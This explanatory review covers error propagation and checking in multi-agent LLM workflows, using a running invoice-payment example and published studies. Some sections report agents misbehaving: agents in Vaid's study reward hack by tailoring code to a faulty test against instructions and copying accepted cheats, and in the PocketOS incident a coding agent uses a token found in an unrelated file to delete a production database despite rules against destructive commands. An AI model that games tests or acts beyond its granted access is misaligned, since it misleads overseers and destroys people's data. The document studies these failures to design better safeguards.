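In 31% of the runs, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem. Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none removed all of the wrong state and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agents returned to the same loop. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the fault lay in a plan, task description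 or stopping rule that the restored run would have followed again.

These figures describe only failed runs. A run is more likely to succeed if agents find and fix an error, so such runs are less likely to appear in this sample. The absence of successful responses is therefore partly a result of how the runs were selected, and it does not show how often agents usually repair their errors. Even in this sample, they repaired some. In 11 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure after the decisive step that people had marked. In most of these runs, the marked step was a real error, but the agents fixed it before a different error caused the run to fail.

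The study has two other limitations. The annotator was itself a language model, Anthropic's Claude, and nobody has yet compared its records with those of human annotators working to the same instructions. The error origins it marked fell within one step of the human-marked decisive step in 59% of the Who&When runs, but this is only a rough check because the two are not meant to coincide exactly. Also, in 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system. The study therefore offers evidence on how a mistaken belief leads to a wrong answer, but almost none on how it leads to a harmful action in such a system, such as a mistaken payment.

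### Whether early errors cause later ones

An earlier error does not necessarily cause a later one, since a confusing task could produce both. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) tested whether one error caused another by replaying failed runs with the earlier error repaired. A language model rewrote the faulty step, and the agent's reasoning continued from there with all tool results unchanged. Another model judged whether the later error still appeared.

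For several pairs of error types, repairing the earlier error made the later one less frequent. For example, correcting a formatting error reduced later failures to keep track of context, and correcting a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action reduced the number of runs that stopped too early. This is stronger evidence that one error causes another than the order of events alone, although language models made both the repairs and the judgements, and some pairs had few runs. The replays also kept the tool results fixed, so they leave out any error that spreads through an outside system, as the wrong account number does through the supplier record.

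An early error can also make later results wrong even when the later steps contain no new mistake. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on long data-analysis sessions averaging 33 requests, many of which relied on results from much earlier in the session. The best model answered 48% of the requests correctly, and accuracy across the models fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a session and the last.

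Depending on the model, between 52% and 69% of the failures were specific to long sessions. In the largest group, the agent worked correctly but started from an earlier result that was wrong. An agent can therefore keep giving wrong answers without making any new mistakes, unlike in self-conditioning, where mistakes in its history make new ones more likely. Inherited errors explain only part of the decline, because some later requests were also harder, such as those that returned to an earlier version of the analysis.

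The agents also took fewer steps on each request as a session went on, averaging 4.3 fewer by the late stages. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents relied more on what they had already built and checked it less, which would make early errors more likely to survive. In an invoice run, a payment step might similarly take the account number from the working data without reopening the PDF.

### A threshold for spread among agents

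When agents read one another's messages, one of them can pass a false claim to several others, and they can pass it back. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in much the same way as epidemiologists model an infection. They follow a single false claim through rounds of messages, using these quantities:

- β is the probability that an agent which has adopted the claim gets an agent that reads its output to adopt it in the next round.
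- δ is the probability that an agent which has adopted the claim drops it in a given round, for example because it corrects itself.
- A is a matrix that records who reads whom. Its entry a_ij is 1 if agent i reads the output of agent j, and 0 if not.
- ρ(A), the spectral radius of A, is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. It measures how strongly the links multiply exposure from round to round in the long run. If every agent reads k others, ρ(A) is k.

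Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. The model gives the probability for the next round as

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) [1 − ∏_j (1 − β a_ij s_j(t))]

The first term covers the case in which the agent already held the claim and keeps it. The second covers the case in which it did not hold the claim, but at least one of the agents it reads passes it on. While all the probabilities are small, they eventually grow by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round. This factor is above 1, so that the error grows early on, when

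βρ(A) > δ

For five agents with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.25, the links between them determine whether the claim spreads. In a full mesh, every agent reads the other four, so ρ(A) is 4 and βρ(A) is 0.4. This exceeds δ, so the claim spreads, at first by about 15% per round. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with each of the other four, which do not read one another. ρ(A) is then 2, the square root of the number of outer agents, and βρ(A) is 0.2. This is below δ, so the claim dies out, shrinking by about 5% per round in the long run.

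The threshold describes the long run, but in a star the early spread also depends on which agent starts with the claim. If the central agent starts with it, then after one round that agent still holds the claim with probability 0.75, and each outer agent has adopted it with probability 0.1. The expected number of agents holding the claim rises from 1 to 1.15, although it falls later. If an outer agent starts with the claim, the expected number falls to 0.85 after one round.

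Xie and colleagues found a far larger difference in two real star-shaped frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. A claim planted in the central agent reached every agent in both frameworks. When the claim was planted in an outer agent, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

The worked example uses more optimistic values than Xie and colleagues estimated. When they fitted the model to observed spread, β was between 0.37 and 0.92 and δ was never above 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim once they had adopted it. With values like these, any group in which messages can travel in a loop is above the threshold. The claim reached every agent in five of the six frameworks tested, and reviewer or quality-assurance agents did not reliably stop it.

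That result probably overstates how easily an ordinary mistake spreads. Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the system-level instructions of the agent that started the work. The notice was plausible, and an agent has good reason to trust its instructions, so the notice carried more authority than another agent's arithmetic slip would.

The threshold can also understate the risk. In a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, ρ(A) is 0 and the condition for growth is never met. An error can still reach every agent in the chain, although it cannot return to earlier agents and reinforce itself. In the chain-shaped frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, the claim did pass from one agent to the next. The eight steps of the invoice run are mostly such a chain, so a low ρ(A) would not justify letting it run unattended.

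### Adding up the routes through a workflow

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, present REPA, a model that does handle one-way chains. They run the same question twice under the same conditions, but inject an error into one run. Another language model then scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. From many such pairs, the researchers estimate how each agent responds to a change in its input. Agents pass on most of the change if they trust their input, but little of it if they correct errors.

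These responses go into a matrix W. For each link in the workflow, W contains the share of a change in one agent's output that reappears in the output of the agent that reads it. To predict the effect on the whole system, REPA adds up the powers of this matrix:

S = W^0 + W^1 + W^2 + … + W^L

W^0 represents the change at the agent where it starts. W^1 contains the effects that travel along one link, W^2 those that travel along two, and so on up to L, the length of the longest route. If agents give each other feedback in several rounds, REPA treats each round as a separate set of steps, so no route returns to its starting point and the sum is finite.

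Suppose the agent that reads invoices sends the account number both to the paying agent and to the records agent, which passes it on to the paying agent. If every link passes on half of any change, a change of 1 at the reading agent produces a change of 0.5 at the paying agent directly and 0.25 through the records agent, or 0.75 in total. Counting only the direct link would underestimate the effect by a third. The real W is more detailed than this example because REPA scores four kinds of error separately and allows one kind to turn into another.

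Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models in six workflows. They compared its predictions with those of a regression from the injected error to the final output, which ignored the agents in between. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for the regression, where 1 means that the predictions put the cases in the correct order. Knowing how the agents connect therefore helps a great deal in identifying the most susceptible set-ups.

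REPA is less useful for predicting the size of the effect. On scores between 0 and 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the regression. The scores also measure how much a message's content changes, not the chance that the task fails. A company could use such a model to decide which version of a workflow to examine first, but not to estimate how many wrong payments to expect.

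In separate measurements of accuracy, Yu and colleagues found that a factual error in an input the agents shared lowered mean accuracy across the six workflows by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same error in just one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points.

The studies measured different things, which may partly explain why this result seems to conflict with the frameworks in which a claim planted at one agent reached all the others. Xie and colleagues counted the agents that adopted a claim, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, and many answers were wrong even without an injected error. In Yu's tests, the agents that did not receive the error could also still use an unaltered input, and an error in one place is less dangerous when other agents have an independent source to check it against.

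Runs share the supplier record, so once step 4 has overwritten the account number, runs whose invoices lack bank details have nothing to compare the new number with.

### Dividing one task among several agents

Dividing the work among several agents might limit the spread of errors, since each agent has less to get wrong and the others can check its work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations of models, tasks and team structures. All had the same tools and the same total token budget.

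In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task among themselves. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents also talk to each other directly.

The best-known result of the study is that errors are amplified 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. These are "trace-level" figures. They estimate, from the tokens in the logs, how much extra work arises from failures of coordination, so 17.2 does not mean that 17 times as many tasks fail. Kim and colleagues also define a task-level figure, the failure rate of the team divided by that of a single agent, which they put at about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column of this table applies that definition to the average success rates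 in the paper:

| Structure | Average success | Trace-level amplification | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Independent teams do worst on both measures, which supports the idea that some form of checking between agents is useful. But the difference in failures is about a sixth, not a factor of four. The trace-level measure is also puzzling because it is supposed to reflect coordination failures, yet it is highest for teams whose agents exchange no messages and in which Kim and colleagues found no coordination failures.

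Their statistical model also gives little support to the larger figures. After controlling for other team properties, trace-level amplification was not a significant predictor of success. The full model explained about 37% of the variation in success among held-out configurations (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler version using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The full model was better at choosing between structures, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations.

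Average success rates understate how much the kind of task mattered. In PlanCraft, a test where an agent crafts items in the game Minecraft, each action depends on the one before. A single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time. Every kind of team did worse, from 34.6% for hybrid teams (a relative loss of 39%) down to 17.0% for independent teams (a relative loss of 70%).

The losses on PlanCraft appear from the logs to be partly due to coordination overhead, not only to errors that spread. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A centralised team split these steps, giving the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The token budget was fixed, so the team's messages left fewer tokens for planning.

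In financial analysis, by contrast, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could look into company filings, news and operations at the same time. On WorkBench, a test of common office tasks that is closer to paying invoices, the effect of using a team ranged from a relative loss of 11% to a gain of 6%. Because most steps of an invoice run have to wait for the previous one, the company would gain little from dividing a single invoice among agents. It would gain more from an agent that checks the account number against an independent source.

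### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can pick up ways of working from one another, as well as false claims. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program could not pass. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

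When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Team agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of them did. Vaid traced this to a statement in their instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same statement, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and the statement was absent.

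In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. The "accepted" label may work as permission, since agents often cited it in their written reasoning. But the record also contained a method that passes the test, while every honest solution in it failed, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats too. A review step that rejects bad work may therefore also need to keep that work away from other agents.

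Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. It was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment with smaller teams, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

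How far this applies to other work is uncertain. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The choice of model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Still, similar conditions could arise in an invoice system if one run skips the match with the purchase order and the shared log lists its payment as successful. Later runs that consult the log would then see an accepted shortcut.

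Starting each task with a fresh agent may limit this kind of spread. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then continued to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. New agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

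## Automatic checks between steps

A harness can hold back a step's result until it passes an automatic check, called a gate, so that an error doesn't reach other agents, shared records or the bank. The gate can accept the result, reject it and have the step run again, correct it, or stop the run. It can only correct a result if it has access to the right value, and running the step again only helps if the second result is likely to differ.

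What a gate catches depends mostly on what it compares the result with. In the invoice example, the agent has misread a 7 as a 1 in the supplier's account number:

| Compared with | What the gate tests | Does it catch the misread digit? |
|---|---|---|
| A schema (a description of the permitted format) | The account number has the right length and contains only digits | No, the wrong number has a valid format |
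| A recalculation | The items on the invoice add up to the total | No, though it would catch many misread amounts |
| The source document | A second reading of the PDF gives the same number | Only if the second reading does not repeat the mistake |
| The live supplier record | The record holds the same number | Yes, but only before step 4 overwrites the record |
| The bank's live data | The account is in the supplier's name | Yes, if the bank offers such a check |
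| Another model's judgement | A second model finds the run's reasoning sound | Probably not, unless it can also see one of the sources above |

Comparing the number with the supplier record is easy, and the agent did so in step 4, but it explained the difference away. Because agents often don't use contrary evidence, a fixed rule that stops the run when the two numbers differ is safer than leaving the decision to the agent. However, the rule also stops the run whenever a supplier really has changed banks.

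### Checks after every hand-off

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested how much the position of a check matters. Four agents worked in sequence to write financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text. Across 140 reports, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures right after the first agent finished, mostly by 15 to 40%.

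The altered figures became harder to recognise as they moved through the workflow. GPT-4o, without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of them in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the final text. The share found by a simple program that compared figures with the known correct values also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%. By the final text, the analyst might have turned a wrong cost into a growth rate, and the writer might have added a reason for the growth.

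In a separate experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the same number-matching program either once, after the last agent, or after every hand-off:

| | No checks | One check at the end | Checks after every hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Error-free reports | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality rating (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The early checks had an advantage besides timing, because the final check could detect an error but not correct it, with no agent coming after it. A final check that could send a report back might have done much better than 58.4%. The program also had the correct figures to compare with. A company will have these for some data, such as known bank accounts, but not for everything an agent writes.

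The three gates between the agents flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the 346 altered figures, in order. Singh and Pawar conclude that the first gate is worth more than the other two combined, but many of the figures were no longer in the text when the later gates ran, so those gates could not flag them. After the first gate had flagged most of the errors, 70.2% of all the altered figures were still in the analyst's output. The later gates found few new errors, since all three together flagged only 76.9%, but they seem to have been useful because they repeated warnings that an agent had not acted on.

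When a gate found a wrong figure, it attached a note with the right one for the next agent. In 32.7% of caught cases, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent didn't include the correction, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar attribute most of the drop in the quality rating to these gaps, since the rating measured internal consistency and gave no credit for accuracy. In an invoice run, the harness could avoid this problem by writing the corrected account number directly into the payment data.

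A gate that compares each step only with the one before it will miss inherited errors, such as the wrong account number that step 5 copies exactly. To catch these, the CHARM system in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) checks every stage against the evidence that the agent originally retrieved. It also checks for sudden changes in meaning between stages and for confidence that rises without new evidence. On sets of multi-step questions, CHARM detected 89.4% of errors that spread between stages, with a false alarm rate of 5.3%, and added about 0.2 seconds per stage.

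The original evidence can be wrong too. CHARM guards against this by comparing later stages with both the top retrieved document and a summary of three retrieved documents. For the invoice agent, a copy of the supplier record from before the run could serve as a second reference.

### Sherlock

Number-matching costs almost nothing, but checks that use a language model can be expensive. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, found that adding one to a single output could multiply the cost by up to 53.2 and the time by up to 28.9. Their system, Sherlock, therefore checks only some steps, which it chooses by deliberately introducing faults:

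1. Run the workflow normally and record the final answer. The researchers set the model's sampling temperature to 0, so that random variation would not affect the comparison.
2. Introduce a fault at one step by changing its instructions, removing some of its context or replacing its output. The mix of faults follows the frequencies that an earlier study found in real agent failures.
3. Run all the later steps again and measure how much worse the final answer is. The average loss over many faults is the step's influence on the result.
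4. Place checks on the steps with the most influence until the budget runs out.
5. Choose a type of check for each of these steps. The options range from asking the same model to revise its answer to a debate between two models, and a small trained model weighs the expected gain in accuracy against the cost.
6. Let later steps continue speculatively while the check runs. If the check changes the result substantially, discard the work that relied on it and run those steps again.

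Ro and colleagues derived an order of priority from more than 15,000 runs of over 100 workflows. The last step had the most influence, followed by the first, and then by the steps that combine the most inputs. Errors in the middle did less harm because later steps often corrected them. Sherlock can apply this order to similar new workflows without introducing faults again.

Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% compared with no checks. Its checks cost 26.0% less than those of a rival method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error. Running later steps before the checks finished shortened the average time to a fully checked answer by 22%, 31% and 49% on the three benchmarks, but those steps are wasted if a check changes the result. If that happens 10% of the time and the later steps that have already run cost $2, the expected waste is 20 cents.

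These results come from a small, 8-billion-parameter model working on reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks. None of these tasks involved a payment or any other action that can't be undone by discarding the result. An invoice agent could safely work ahead through steps that only read or calculate, but it should wait for the check before it changes the supplier record in step 4 or releases money in step 6.

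Sherlock's measure of influence would also need to change, because it covers only the final answer. In the invoice run, the last step closes a ledger entry, which is easy to reopen, but the costly mistake happens two steps earlier. A company could introduce faults in the same way in a test copy of its workflow and measure the money lost instead of the accuracy of the last output.

### Voting on very small steps

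A workflow can also check a result by comparing it with further attempts at the same step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that did this at every step of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER made all of them correctly, although it used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that did not reason at length before answering.

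In MAKER, each call to the model makes a single move. The model receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER asks repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each attempt is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

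With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million steps, so the system would solve the whole puzzle about 34% of the time. Raising k to 4 brings that to 99%. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting remains practical over a million steps. In MAKER, k = 3 was enough because the model was right more than 99% of the time.

The steps must be small because the number of calls needed to reach a decision grows exponentially with the number of moves per call. If each call made ten moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if all ten matched.

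MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. The error rate was around one in 1,000 for short answers but about one in ten for those longer than roughly 700 tokens. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them led to more steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Several properties of Towers of Hanoi made this possible:

- The prompt contained a complete strategy, so the model never had to plan.
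- A few lines of text described the position completely, so no call needed the history of the run.
- Each position had exactly one correct next move, so a program could compare answers by exact match.
- The steps were so similar that Meyerson and colleagues could estimate the error rate from a sample and choose k in advance.
- A move changed nothing outside the puzzle, so the model could make many attempts without any harm.

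Reading an amount from an invoice has some of these properties, but deciding whether a supplier has really changed banks has few, because the answer depends on facts outside the prompt. Meyerson and colleagues also tried having agents divide up the task themselves, which worked well for multiplying five- and six-digit numbers. It is still an open question whether most real work can be divided this finely.

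Voting can also fail when attempts share the same mistake. One of the million steps needed 18 votes because many answers misread the top disk on a peg in the same way. The right answer still won, but when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting makes an error more likely. Suppose the scanned 7 looks so much like a 1 that the model misreads it in 60% of attempts. Voting with k = 3 then chooses the wrong digit 77% of the time. A sharper scan, or a different program to read it, would help more than extra votes.

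### False alarms

Every gate sometimes rejects a correct result, and these false alarms add up over a run. If each of 20 gates independently rejects 2% of correct results, false alarms stop about a third of correct runs (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%). To keep false alarms to 2% of runs, each gate could wrongly reject only about one correct result in 1,000.

Five gates, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, would stop about 18 of the roughly 185 correct invoices the company handles each day, which is more than the 15 or so invoices that contain errors. The number would be lower if the false alarms tended to hit the same invoices, such as poor scans.

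Checks that rely on a model's judgement can have much higher error rates. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, used the same model to carry out simulated customer-service tasks and to check each run at the end. The checker received at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the database. In retail tasks, it rejected 61% of the wrong runs and 17% of the correct ones. In a smaller test with airline tasks, it again rejected 61% of the wrong runs, but 41% of the correct ones.

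Even this crude check may be worthwhile, because it costs less than one cent per run and reduced the share of retail runs that were wrong but accepted from 57% to 21%. Still, the agents failed so often that about two in five accepted runs were wrong. The check also came after the agent had acted, so the agent might already have issued a refund or cancelled an order in a run that the check rejected. Zhang and colleagues estimate the value of a check from the wrong acceptances it prevents, the loss each would have caused and the cost of running the check. They leave out the cost of dealing with correct runs that the check rejects, which for a company could easily exceed one cent.

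*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) controls the rate of false alarms over a whole run. Many checkers score the work after each step and raise an alarm when the score falls below a threshold. The longer a good run is, the more chances it has to fall below the threshold by accident. E-valuator sets its threshold using a few hundred finished runs whose outcome is known. It finds the most suspicious moment in each successful run, then chooses a threshold at which only a set share of these moments, say 5%, would trigger an alarm. That share is the false alarm rate for a whole successful run, however many steps it has.

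What counts as suspicious also matters. E-valuator considers all the scores so far and estimates how much more likely they are in a failed run than in a successful one. In one test on answering questions, where the target was a false alarm rate of at most 40%, the results were as follows:

| | Failing runs caught | Good runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores with an ordinary threshold | 84% | 60% |
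| Raw scores with a whole-run threshold | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

For paying invoices, 31% is still far too many good runs to stop. A stricter threshold for stopping a run reduces false alarms but lets more errors through, and only a better checker improves both. The guarantee also holds only if new runs resemble the old ones, which might change if, for instance, the company starts accepting invoices in another language.

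### Checkers that share the worker's mistakes

A second model adds little if it has the same information as the first. Singh and Pawar asked several models to find the altered figures in the researcher's output without showing them the filings. The weakest found 51.4% and the strongest 87.0%. Nearly all the models did better on altered percentages, which often looked absurd, than on dollar amounts, which could be 15% off and still look normal. An account number offers even less evidence of an error, because one number looks as plausible as another.

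Checkers can also share weaknesses that come from their training. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models used as judges were correlated with those of another type of judge, called a decision model, even when the researchers used more capable versions. Adding judges therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also notes. If two judges each miss 20% of errors independently, both miss only 4%. If they miss the same errors, the second judge adds nothing, and because the two agree, there is no sign that they are wrong.

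Other evidence suggests that judges from different companies make largely different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that on average only 16.1% of their errors overlapped on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This may still be consistent with the finding of correlated errors. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both make, two independent judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%, so an overlap of 16% could be more than chance would produce.

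In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, accepting a wrong answer accounted for 60 to 65% of the three best judges' errors. For payments, this is usually the more expensive mistake. A company that wants a second opinion on an account number would do better to ask the bank who owns the account, because the bank has information that neither the agent nor any judge has.

### Checking in teams of agents

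A team of agents can check many parts of its work without any agent checking the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost under $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

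The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's program did. The share was 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at most about 5 points lower with two other models. The team agents were less likely to run the finished program on real patient data, so they found fewer of its failures. When they found one, they were less likely to try to fix it, often because it lay outside the part they had been given. In a statistical analysis, these differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap. The analysis does not prove that they caused it, because the researchers observed this behaviour rather than assigning it.

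More reviewing did not consistently bring the teams back to the level of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tried pairing each coder with a reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not consistently restore that level either.

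Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked much better. Averaged over the five models, it raised the share of sepsis cases detected by 26 points over the ordinary team, compared with 24 points for a single agent. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements from the manager, and it gained 32 points. A safety lead alone helped some models much more than others. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, it gained only 1.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the combination and 12.4 for a single agent. All the models were versions of Claude.

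The gates in an invoice run can leave the same kind of gap. One may check the format of the account number, another the total and a third the match with the purchase order, yet all three will pass the invoice with the misread digit. The company therefore needs a gate before step 6 that checks the whole payment against the original sources and can stop it.

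## Shared access and storage, and how isolation limits the damage

A gate before step 6 protects the company only if every payment has to go through it. If the invoice agent finds the bank password in a file, it can log in and pay directly without passing the gate. The company's possible losses then depend on what else the password opens and whether the company has a copy of its records that the agent cannot reach. Isolation means separating data, permissions and resources so that a failure in one part cannot reach another. In two incidents in 2026, agents deleted live databases because several of these separations were missing.

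### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that held its customers' bookings. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

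Accounts differ on which credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that it found a key for Amazon's cloud service, deleted the database, and then went looking for the backups. But Crane and Abdelwahab both write that it used an access token for Railway, and they print the same command, a single request to delete one storage volume. They disagree about much else, so their agreement on this is good evidence that Smith's version is wrong. If they are right, the agent never separately decided to delete the backups, and a rule against deleting backups might not have saved them.

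| What happened | Missing separation |
|---|---|
| While working in staging, a test copy of the service, the agent met a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. | Nothing confined the agent's commands to staging. |
| It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. | The token was among files the agent could read. |
| Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. | The token's permissions went far beyond its purpose. |
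| The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the production database. | The same token worked for both test and production. |
| Railway's interface deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. | There was no delay between the request and its effect. |
| The volume's backups disappeared with it. | The backups depended on the volume they were supposed to protect. |
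| The newest backup that Crane could still use was three months old. | PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere. |

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping these businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

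Railway recovered the database, and PocketOS got all its data back. Crane, writing before the recovery, believed that Railway had kept the backups only in the deleted volume. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer.

They also disagree about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but the page for creating them did not make the choice clear. This only partly answers Crane, because such tokens limit where the agent can act but not what it can do there. A token for managing the live service's domains would probably have needed access to the production project, so it might still have been able to delete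 the volume. A permission covering only domains would have been safer.

The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what led to the action, though Crane calls this one a confession. The instructions did not prevent the deletion, and Crane concludes that the token system and the hosting interface have to enforce such rules because a model can ignore written ones.

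### A live database used as a disposable one

Later in 2026 there were reports of three more large deletions, and they vary in how well the evidence supports them.

In September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's project in 103 seconds. The report relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

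TV4, a Swedish broadcaster, confirms that the whole edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* is gone, but its investigation found that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). In October, the newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that an AI agent deleted the season. Its sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had let the agent into its server. TV4 first blamed human error and a failed backup, which did not rule out AI involvement, as Landymore (2026) noted in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. Priestley reported the investigation's finding five days later. TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027, and Mastiff can edit the show again because the raw footage survived.

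In the best-documented case, a developer reported that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the live database of a personal website on 28 July (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1676*). This report too comes from the developer's own Reddit post, but other sources confirm that the command involved can do this kind of damage. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), gives the fullest account.

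The developer had connected the agent to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool that records each change to a database's structure in files called migrations. One of Prisma's commands compares structures by replaying the migrations in a second, temporary database, which Prisma's *About the shadow database* calls the shadow database. Prisma empties the shadow database before each replay without asking for confirmation, because it isn't supposed to hold data anyone needs. The agent entered the live database's address where the shadow database's address belonged, so Prisma emptied the live database.

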